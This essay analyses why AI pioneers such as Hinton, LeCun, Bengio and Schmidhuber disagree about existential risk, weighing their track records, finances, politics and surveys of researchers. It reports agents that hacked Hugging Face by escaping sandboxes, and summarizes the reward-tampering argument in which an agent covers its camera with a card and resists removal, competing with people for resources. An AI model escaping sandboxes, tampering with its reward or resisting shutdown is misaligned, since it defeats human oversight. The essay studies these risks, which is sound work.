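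*Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, by Hilary and Menzly, is closer to the contrarian hypothesis because it measured disagreement as well as accuracy. Analysts whose predictions of company earnings had beaten the median for the previous four quarters tended to be less accurate the next time, and also further from the consensus. Luck running out could explain the drop in accuracy but not, by itself, the move away from the consensus. HKUST's *Overconfidence can put halt winning streaks* (2012) reports that managers, too, were more likely to make a less accurate forecast after a run of accurate ones, based on 5,768 forecasts from 1994 to 2007. Hilary and Hsu, who ran that study, think successful managers give too much weight to their private information and too little to public signals.

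These results make it plausible that success encourages some dissent. But they concern analysts' success over a few quarters, whereas the pioneers had one success that took decades. Analysts also learn within months whether a new forecast was wrong, while someone who predicts that AI will or won't cause human extinction may wait many years to find out.

Experts are often overconfident, whether or not they have just succeeded. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53 percent confident on average but correct 23 percent of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts over 20 years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He says in Knowledge at Wharton's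 *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events the experts considered 90 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time.

Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts' way of thinking affected their accuracy in Tetlock's study, while their years of experience did not. "Hedgehogs," who apply one big idea to everything, forecast worse than "foxes," who draw on many. Tetlock says the media prefer hedgehogs for their confident stories. The public may therefore hear the pioneers' most confident remarks far more often than their doubts.

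All four had their success, but they don't sound equally sure. Hinton said in the Nobel interview that it is crazy to claim either that everything will be fine or that AI will inevitably take over. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI would become smarter than people within about five to 20 years. LeCun said in 2025 that there was "absolutely no way" that bigger language models would reach human level within two years. He is more careful about his own program, telling Brown University that, at the very best, researchers might know within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI, and that it is "almost certainly much harder than we think." Success alone doesn't explain why LeCun is so much more certain about a rival method than about his own.

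None of them can be expected to be very precise about existential risk, which is a question about decades. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, professional forecasters judge their own uncertainty fairly well for the coming year but not for longer periods.

### Lucky contrarians and forgotten ones

Being right against the majority may even be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang studied economic forecasts that *The Wall Street Journal* published from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average (RealClearMarkets, *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, 2011). The analyst with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

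Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when few others did. He credited his prediction to a conversation with a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

The explanation is that careful people rarely make extreme predictions. Denrell and Fang (2010) derive this from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* and support it with two laboratory experiments. Suppose a careful forecaster makes two extreme predictions in every 100 and gets one right, while a reckless one makes 20 and gets two right. The reckless forecaster has twice as many famous successes, even though only a tenth of their extreme predictions come true, compared with half of the careful forecaster's.

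The pioneers don't resemble Sohn very closely. They worked on one idea for decades, and they had evidence for it along the way. LeCun told Intel that his networks kept achieving the best results on a standard test of handwritten digits while most researchers ignored them. The pioneers also helped make their prediction come true, which an inflation forecaster can't do.

Survivorship is a bigger problem. Contrarians who turned out to be wrong rarely became famous, so they are missing from the stories people learn from. Denrell argued in a 2003 paper, cited in *Forecasting Charlatans* (2011), that people who study only successes get an oversimplified idea of what success requires. Hinton's example of continental drift has this weakness, because a boy listening to the radio in the 1950s was unlikely to hear a program about a geological theory that everyone had rightly rejected.

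### How much is one success worth?

Suppose that contrarians with good judgment eventually turn out to be right 40 percent of the time, and other contrarians 10 percent of the time. If someone starts out thinking that a certain contrarian is equally likely to be of either kind, then learning that he was right should change the estimate to

*P*(good judgment | right) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

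So one success raises the probability that a contrarian has good judgment from 50 to 80 percent. If just one contrarian in ten has good judgment, the same success raises the probability from 10 to only about 31 percent.

The example also illustrates survivorship bias. Of the 100 contrarians, 50 have good judgment and 50 don't. Twenty of the first group and five of the second turn out to be right. The other 75 are wrong, including 30 with good judgment. Anyone who had heard only of the 25 successes would think that contrarians who persist always turn out to be right.

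A success like this is a reason to take Hinton's warnings more seriously than a stranger's. But LeCun had the same success. It multiplies the odds that each man has good judgment by four, so the factor cancels when a reader compares them, and their records give no reason to prefer one man's view of AI risk to the other's. The four men's records do lend some support to the few beliefs they all share, such as that machines will eventually surpass people. Even there, four successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four men backed neural networks and were proved right largely together.

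Predictions about the disputed questions would be more informative. Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin reported Hinton's reply, which was that rogue agents communicating with one another had recently seemed like science fiction to people and that this has since happened. The Hugging Face hack supports him on that point, but it does little to settle his argument with LeCun, because LeCun also expects early failures and thinks people will learn from them.

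LeCun made a prediction that is easier to check in October 2025, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that world models would be the dominant approach to AI within three to five years, and that "nobody in their right mind" would still use language models like today's. If that has happened by October 2030, he will have been right against the majority twice. But both times he will have been right about how to build AI, not about whether people can control it.

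## Employers, money, politics and values as rival explanations

If employers shape opinions about AI risk, a researcher at an AI company should play down the danger while he works there and sound more worried once he leaves. Hinton looks like an example. Google paid $44 million in 2013 for the small company he had founded with two students (Fortune, 2023), and he began warning about extinction when he left Google ten years later. LeCun, however, kept saying the same things about AI risk after he left Meta.

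### Why Hinton left Google

*The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) gives Hinton's three reasons for leaving Google. At 75, he was finding technical work harder because there were so many details to remember. He wanted to praise Google's conduct, which would be more credible from someone who no longer worked there. He also wanted to escape the "inevitable self-censorship" of working for any organization. According to Fortune, he told *MIT Technology Review* that week that he couldn't talk about safety without worrying about Google's business "as long as I'm paid by Google."

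The last reason concerns what Hinton felt free to say. By his own account, he changed his mind early in 2023, while he still worked at Google, so his job may have delayed the warning by a few months but doesn't explain the belief. Google hadn't kept him entirely quiet before then. In 2015 he told a reporter that he considered controlling AI hopeless, but he expected the problem to be decades away, so the remark did Google little harm.

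A grudge against Google doesn't explain Hinton's warning either. He told Lazarus that Google had acted responsibly by holding back its chatbots, and he blamed Microsoft for forcing Google to release them.

If Hinton is right about self-censorship, the silence of people who still work at AI companies is weak evidence that they aren't worried.

### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun joined Meta in 2013 and announced on 19 November 2025 that he would leave, according to Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025). Besides his dispute with Meta over language models, The Decoder reported friction over tighter controls on publishing research and over politics, since LeCun criticized the Trump administration while Mark Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. None of these disputes was about existential risk. LeCun dismissed that risk in 2023, when he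 worked at Meta, and again in 2026, after he had left, so a Meta salary can't explain his current view.

It might have influenced him earlier. When he told Ford in 2018 that nobody should worry about a robot takeover, he had already worked at the company for five years. But Bengio, a university professor, said much the same in Ford's book.

LeCun's departure from Meta also wasn't a clean test of the employer explanation, because his new company has a stake in the question too. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, so the new investors got about 23 percent of the company (1.03 / 4.53). LeCun is its executive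 chairman. According to Becher's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (2026), he has also advised Hiro Capital, one of the firms that led the round.

In August 2026 LeCun joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million that invests $1 million to $5 million in young AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*). He therefore has a financial interest in other AI startups as well as his own.

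LeCun's company, AMI Labs, advertises agents that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails." He also argues that this design will make advanced AI safe, so he now has a financial reason to believe that argument.

But a company that sells controllable AI also benefits if customers fear AI that can't be controlled. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, someone in LeCun's position who cared only about sales would have called the hack proof that nobody can control agents built on language models. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and said such incidents were preventable. His business interests therefore explain his confidence in guardrails better than they explain his calm about today's agents. Someone who suspects his motives could reply that widespread fear would lead to rules that AMI Labs must follow too. That may be true, but then the financial explanation would fit anything he had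 said about the hack.

### Who pays for LawZero

Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause work on more powerful systems, as the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* mentions. His nonprofit, LawZero, did not exist until 27 months later. Goldman lists its backers as the Gates Foundation and two funders concerned with existential risk, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute. The institute had organized the 2023 letter. Bengio agreed with the institute about the danger well before it supported LawZero, so the money can't have caused his alarm.

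LawZero could make Bengio's alarm harder to give up. If he decided that the risk was tiny, LawZero would lose its purpose and probably some of its donors. It also gives him an interest in being hopeful about Scientist AI, and he says his work there made him hopeful.

LeCun and Bengio are thus each especially confident in the safety of the design their own organization is developing. This could be innocent, because people tend to found organizations around ideas they already believe in. LeCun published his design more than three years before AMI Labs began.

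Money explains Schmidhuber's views less well than those of the other three. He gave his main arguments about risk in 2011, before he co-founded the company NNAISENSE in 2014 and joined King Abdullah University in 2021. He had also hoped for machine successors since he was a teenager.

### Regulation and military use

Party politics doesn't explain how the four men divide over AI risk, although a researcher might judge the danger by whether he likes the rules it would justify. LeCun has criticized the Trump administration, but Forlini notes that Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, shared his view that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face hack.

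Their views on military AI don't distinguish them either. Lazarus reports that Hinton loathed autonomous weapons and had left a job in the United States over government funding of AI. Bengio wanted to ban such weapons while he still considered extinction a distant concern. LeCun's worst case in 2019 was a world war fought by robot armies. Hinton and Bengio opposed military uses for years without warning about losing control of AI, so that opposition can't explain why they began to in 2023.

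The differences are larger on regulation. Taylor reported that in June 2023 LeCun rejected rules meant to stall AI development and said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key." Hinton takes nearly the opposite position. At a Las Vegas conference, he said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is like a car's brakes, but he compared it to the steering wheel. He added that the tobacco industry hadn't wanted rules either (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

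Yet Hinton and Bengio drew different conclusions from the same fear. Bengio signed the letter asking for a pause, but Hinton told the BBC that same spring that he didn't think development should stop. He expected more benefits than risks in the short term, and thought China would take a big lead if the United States stopped.

### Open models and concentrated power

Their sharpest political disagreement is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, the developer can't take the model back. LeCun favors openness partly because he distrusts concentrated power. While still at Meta, he suggested on Threads that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, might believe that "only he is enlightened enough to have access to AI" (quoted in The Decoder).

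Hinton and Bengio distrust concentrated power too. Hinton said in Las Vegas that people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg should not decide how governments regulate AI. Bengio told Goldman that LawZero's board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, should help keep its technology from becoming "a tool of domination." Schmidhuber expects falling prices to make AI available to everyone anyway.

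Whether spreading the technology makes people safer depends on how much harm one copy can do. Suppose each holder of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If *n* holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each company or user with access to a model independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about five in a million with five companies and 63 percent with a million users. If no user could cause a catastrophe with the model, the chance would be zero in both cases, and open release would weaken the big companies without reducing safety. The calculation leaves out people who would use their copies for defense, which matters if defense is easier than attack.

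A researcher's opinion of the danger can determine his opinion of open models. Bengio seems to have worried about the danger first. He writes in his 2023 essay that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some code should be kept from the public. Once he was worried, he stressed that someone with very little data and almost no money could retrain a harmless-looking model for malicious purposes. It is harder to tell which belief LeCun held first, and his two beliefs support each other. If models are harmless, opening them is safe, and someone who values openness has a reason to hope that they are harmless.

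Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Las Vegas, thinks the choice between open and closed AI is artificial. She pointed out that nuclear physicists publish most of their science while governments tightly control uranium. The closest equivalent for AI might be to publish methods but keep the weights of the most dangerous models private.

### LeCun on effective altruism and company motives

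Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and part of it focuses on risks from AI. LeCun told Forlini that the movement is "super toxic" and a "complete disaster," and that its followers inside AI companies make poor decisions out of "paranoia." He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

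The movement may well explain why some people at AI companies worry, but it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio do. Hinton says a language model's grasp of jokes shocked him, and Bengio read Russell's book in 2019 but grew alarmed only after ChatGPT came out. Amodei has a brother-in-law in the movement, which could explain where he heard an argument but not whether the argument is good.

LeCun also suspects commercial motives. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026)). Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, said that companies which had warned of extinction were lobbying for laws against open-weight models, which people can use for free.

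That is a plausible motive. If a law required $10 million worth of safety tests, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford them, while a startup might have to close.

But LeCun also told Forlini that executives who talk about AI killing everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." Both claims could be true if the talk hurts the industry's reputation but brings its leaders favorable laws. The commercial explanation is harder to reconcile with his opinion that Amodei is "completely deluded," which implies that Amodei believes what he says. The accusation also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, since Hinton left his company before warning about extinction and Bengio urges safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies. Their warnings might still be useful to those companies.

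In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun also complains that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. If so, that is a good reason to word such warnings carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### Age, family and self-image

Retirement made it easier for Hinton to speak, but the four men's views do not divide by age. Hinton and Bengio, the two who changed their minds, are the oldest and the youngest. When Hinton left Google, LeCun was 62, Schmidhuber 60 and Bengio 59.

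Bengio's family influenced his views on AI risk. He wrote in 2023 that his 20-month-old grandchild was very present in his thoughts, and he told Goldman that the danger "exploded in my face" when he wondered whether his children would have a future. But he already had children when he read Russell's book. Love for them explains why he found the danger unbearable once he believed in it, and perhaps why he won't accept even a 1 percent risk, but it gives him no way to estimate how large the risk is. Such values matter most in judging whether machine succession would be bad, a question none of the research programs answers.

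Bengio thinks his self-image kept him from taking the danger seriously sooner. He had built his career and identity around doing something useful for humanity, and after reading Russell he still felt good about his work while "somehow looking the other way." He calls this motivated cognition, and told Goldman that people can keep a thought from even occurring to them when it conflicts with their picture of themselves. He believes the same bias affects companies that see themselves as inherently beneficial and therefore think they must stay at the frontier.

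The same account fits LeCun. He is proud of what his networks have done for road safety, and he would have to rethink his life's work if he came to share Hinton's fears. Hinton seems at least partly aware of the temptation, since he has said he consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

It now fits Bengio's alarm as well. Since 2023 he has become known for warning about the danger and, more recently, for offering a solution. If the danger turned out to be small, he would have needlessly frightened many people and asked researchers to leave good jobs. In his essay he asks people with strong opinions on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

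His original change of mind is less open to this suspicion. In early 2023, he had reasons of both self-image and career to keep believing that his work was harmless, but he reached the painful conclusion anyway. The conclusion could still be wrong, but wishful thinking is a poor explanation for it.

### When a motive should lower trust

A person's motive for making an argument does not refute it, since someone who profits from a claim can still be right. Anyone can check the reasoning in Russell's coffee robot example without knowing who pays him. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors would have been just as poor a guide to language models if he had never worked for a technology company.

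Motives matter when a listener has to take someone's word for something. The weight of a statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer would call a design safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 3, so a listener who thought the design had a 50 percent chance of being safe should raise that to 75 percent after hearing the engineer call it safe. If a large investment makes the engineer call an unsafe design safe 80 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the listener should move only to 53 percent. The engineer's statement is then very weak evidence that the design is safe, but it still isn't evidence that the design is unsafe.

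This kind of discount applies to both LeCun's assurance that his planners will be controllable and Bengio's confidence that he can build an AI without hidden goals. Readers can judge the arguments both men have published, but those arguments leave questions that only a working system could answer, and for now readers have to rely on each man's confidence for the answers. Tests by people with no stake in AMI Labs or LawZero would be better evidence than either man's word.

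## What surveys and researchers with similar programs show

With only four researchers, almost any difference in background can look like an explanation. Suppose a yes-or-no trait has nothing to do with AI risk, and each man has it with probability 1/2. There are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely combinations. In two of them the trait divides the pioneers perfectly, because Hinton and Bengio both have it and LeCun and Schmidhuber both lack it, or the reverse:

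*P*(perfect fit) = 2/16 = 1/8

Someone who checks ten independent traits of this kind will probably find at least one that fits:

*P*(at least one perfect fit) = 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

Of the four, only Hinton and Bengio led laboratories in Canada, and only LeCun and Schmidhuber have made it their goal to build machines that plan with world models. Statistically, the two traits explain the split over AI risk equally well. World models seem the better explanation only because there is an argument connecting them to risk, and nobody has a similar argument for leading a laboratory in Canada.

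Such coincidences would be rare in a larger group. If six of 12 researchers were worried, a random trait would perfectly separate the worried from the unworried only once in 2,048 tries. Someone who checked ten random traits would find a perfect match about 0.5 percent of the time.

### A survey of what experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing whether technical beliefs correlate with views on risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 percent) answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical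 research.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

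LeCun fits the first cluster fairly well and Hinton the second. Bengio fears that AI will be an uncontrollable agent and is trying to build something closer to a controllable tool. Schmidhuber fits neither, because he expects machines to have their own goals and isn't alarmed by that.

Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. The average ratings differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
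|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The group with the most confidence in existing methods is also by far the most worried. One would expect this if LeCun's first argument, that today's methods won't lead to human-level AI, is a common reason for calm. Some written answers show this reasoning. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought the misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

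The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, after rounding, so they probably come from just seven people. If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5 on existing methods, the average would have fallen from 3.57 to 3.00. The gap between the safety researchers and the academics is still about two and a half times its likely sampling error. That would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if the seven were a random sample, but most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

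Cause and effect are also hard to separate in this comparison. People often go into safety research because they are worried. They may have concluded that existing methods would lead to AGI, become frightened and changed careers, or they may have picked up both the belief and the fear from their new colleagues. Occupation also doesn't identify a person's research program, since the academics could include people who work on brains, world models and causal reasoning.

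A better test would ignore occupation and check whether individuals who trust existing methods are more likely to worry. Field does not report that correlation. His appendix plots the correlations for two other statements, on whether AGI is too far away to worry about and whether AIs might deserve moral concern. His network of the most strongly correlated beliefs omits the statement about existing methods, which suggests that the link is modest. This is weak evidence, however, because the network also omits the statement about AGI being too far away, which he describes as highly correlated with other beliefs.

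### Does unfamiliarity explain calm?

Field favors another explanation, that many experts are calm because they don't know the arguments. He asked the experts he surveyed how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the technical name for the subgoal argument that Hinton and Bengio both rely on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 58 percent had at most heard the name.

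People who knew these ideas were more worried. Only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity statistically explains about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

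Field also gave each person one of four short passages to read, chosen at random. One was by Russell, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions changed too little for him to establish any effect. If people were unworried mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading a clear statement of them should have changed their opinions more, although a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment.

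Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk doesn't explain the four pioneers' views. In 2019, LeCun argued with Stuart Russell about whether a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off, and was not persuaded that it would. Bengio read Russell's book the same year but did not become alarmed until ChatGPT came out.

### Larger surveys

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has much larger samples. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, or 10 percent on one version of the question. The survey's paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance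 to outcomes as bad as extinction.

These results suggest that the pioneers are less typical of AI researchers than their fame implies. Hinton's usual estimate of 10 to 20 percent is above the median, but a large minority of researchers give 10 percent or more. LeCun's complete lack of worry is further from the middle. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of the whole sample (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) therefore held both views.

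AI Impacts also found a median of 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This seems to conflict with Field's finding that the people least familiar with safety ideas worried least. Both results can be right, because Field's correlation was weak and a median doesn't show how widely answers vary. Someone who has never considered the question may also write "5 percent" because it sounds small and safe, while someone who has studied it may mean the figure literally.

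Survey results can also depend on who is invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who objected that the 2023 survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Her objection assumes that people in different subfields see the risk differently. That is plausible, but someone would need to measure it to judge whether the pioneers' research programs explain their views.

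The wording of a survey question also affects the results. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that existential threat was not the main answer. But a researcher can name misinformation first and still think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction.

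More recent surveys group opinions in other ways. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025, reading one another's reasons between rounds. On average, they saw a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but those categories are too broad to separate researchers who build world models from those who specialize in language.

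No published survey appears to have compared researchers' estimates of existential risk by research program. AI Impacts has compared estimates from industry and academia and from different regions, and the median in every group was at least 5 percent. A direct test would be to ask researchers first what they think AI still lacks, then when they expect AI to have it, and last how large they think the risk is. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200 answers, so adding one question to a survey as large as AI Impacts' would be enough.

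The surveys show that researchers can be concerned about AI risk without having pursued Hinton's or Bengio's research program. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Very few of them can have spent their careers looking for the brain's learning rule or teaching networks to reason.

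### Brain researchers on Hinton's fears

The transfer test checks whether people with a similar research program share the pioneer's view. Former students are poor candidates because they may have learned both the program and the opinion from the pioneer, so independent peers are better.

John Hopfield shared the 2024 physics Nobel with Hinton for work on closely related networks. Hopfield's 1982 network stores memories as stable patterns of activity, and Hinton's Boltzmann machine adds random switching to it. Hopfield signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, weeks before Hinton's public warning. On the day the prize was announced in October 2024, he said that as a physicist he was unnerved by a technology he did not understand well enough to know its limits. He shares Hinton's concern, but he was unnerved by the lack of understanding and control rather than by the ability of digital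 copies to share what they learn.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta to work out how the neocortex functions, came to the opposite conclusion. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that such a model has no more desires than a map does. He argued that human drives come from older parts of the brain, which engineers need not copy. LeCun and Zador made a very similar argument in 2019, and the subgoal argument is an objection to both. Hinton was not yet warning the public in 2021, so at that time his views and Hawkins's might have counted as similar.

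Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley who now works in Paris, is the sharpest critic of Hinton among researchers with early roots in neural networks. In 1986 he designed one of the first recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, and in 1991 he and Hinton co-wrote a paper on networks that divide a task among specialists. He later turned to statistics and economics. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published in *Libération* on 4 October 2026, Cerf (2026) asked him why Hinton and Bengio warn about existential risk. Jordan said Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain functions, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then copy it and combine what the copies learn until it becomes a superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he said.

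Hinton's argument is slightly different. He became alarmed because he thinks backpropagation may work better than the brain's learning rule, which he does not claim to have found. Engineers already pool what copies of a network learn. Jordan has a stronger point if he means that pooling doesn't have to lead to exponential growth, but Hinton's argument requires only that machines become much more capable than people.

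Jordan has other reasons for calm. He sees AI as an economic and social phenomenon, and he blames the Hugging Face hack on bad engineering, saying that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. LeCun explains the hack in much the same way, although Jordan doesn't base his view on world models or energy functions. Jordan, who supervised Bengio's postdoctoral research in the early 1990s, also told Cerf that Bengio is "a little different" because he does work that directly concerns safety.

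Jordan is an imperfect test of whether similar research programs lead to similar views on AI risk. He and Hinton started from similar ideas, but Jordan left that program long before either of them spoke about extinction. If long work on a program shapes a person's views, we would expect the two to disagree about risk.

### Hutter and the covered camera

Schmidhuber has a better match in Marcus Hutter, who developed AIXI, a theory of an ideal agent, on one of Schmidhuber's grants. Hutter has since written repeatedly about the dangers of AI, including in a 2018 review of research on AGI safety. In 2022, he published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this general kind would probably interfere with its own reward, with catastrophic results.

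Their argument goes roughly like this. Suppose people put a number on a screen to show how well things are going, and a camera passes that number to an agent as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has seen:

- the reward is the number on the screen
- the reward is whatever number the camera sees

The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. With invented numbers, say that honest work earns 0.6 per step, that the test costs one step's reward, and that the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the second theory is right, the card raises its reward by 0.4 on every remaining step, a total of 400. If *p* is the probability the agent gives to that theory, the test is worthwhile when

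400 × *p* > 0.6

or whenever *p* is above 0.0015. Once the card works, the agent has a reason to keep anyone from taking it away. More energy and better defenses would always make the reward slightly more secure, so the agent could end up competing with people for resources they need to live.

The conclusion assumes that the agent plans well under uncertainty, loses little by experimenting and can outwit people who try to stop it. The researchers also considered ways around the problem, such as systems that imitate people instead of maximizing reward. The behavior would not surprise Schmidhuber, whose theory counts a machine that activates its own "pleasure center" forever as a success. Hutter and his co-authors treated a similar outcome as a disaster for everyone but the machine.

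Cohen later became a co-author of Bengio's Scientist AI proposal. Hutter and Schmidhuber agree that a powerful reward-seeking machine may not do what people want, so this part of Schmidhuber's view extends to a researcher with a similar program, but his lack of alarm does not.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has moved even closer to Schmidhuber's program. In 2025 his team presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on tests, without requiring proof that the changes help. Clune is trying to build what Schmidhuber imagined, but he has also warned about where AI could lead. In 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* with Hinton, Bengio and 22 others. Field cites that paper for the view that intelligent machines could endanger human civilization.

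### World models and causal reasoning

The *Science* paper also counts against the idea that working on world models makes people calm about AI risk. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, co-wrote it. In 2022 his group used a learned world model to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, the kind of thing LeCun wants from AI. Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's 2022 design, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about future AI and is worried partly because of them.

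The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, is a natural comparison for Bengio because he too has long argued that AI needs more than statistical patterns. Ford interviewed both men for the same 2018 book. Bengio called existential risk science fiction, but Pearl was already concerned. Pearl said that people were breeding a new species of intelligent animals, which would be tame at first but would eventually develop agency of their own. The two men's opinions have been much closer since 2023, but their similar interest in reasoning did not lead them to the same view at the same time.

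Bengio can also point to Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularized the distinction between system 1 and system 2 and was another author of the *Science* paper. But Kahneman had agreed to write the paper with Bengio, so his view of the risk is weak evidence that an interest in reasoning leads people to worry.

### Counting matches and mismatches

| Researcher | Nearest pioneer | What they have in common | Statement on risk | Same view? |
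|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield | Hinton | Networks modeled on memory | Worried, 2023 and 2024 | Yes |
| Hawkins | Hinton | Learning from the brain | Calm, 2021 | No |
| Jordan | Hinton | Early neural networks | Calm, 2026 | No |
| Pearl | Bengio | Causes and reasoning | Worried, 2018 | Yes, since 2023 |
| Abbeel | LeCun | World models for robots | Worried, 2024 | No |
| Byrnes | LeCun | Planning with a world model | Worried, 2023 | No |
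| Hutter | Schmidhuber | Theory of ideal agents | Worried, 2022 | No |
| Clune | Schmidhuber | Self-improving AI | Worried, 2024 | No |

The table has two matches and six mismatches, but the way some people were selected makes this weaker evidence against the transfer test than it seems. Abbeel and Clune are included because they signed a warning with Hinton and Bengio, and Byrnes because he works on AI safety. A list drawn from such sources will contain few people who are calm about AI risk, whatever they work on. These three show that someone can pursue a program like LeCun's or Schmidhuber's and still be worried, but they don't show how many of their colleagues are worried.

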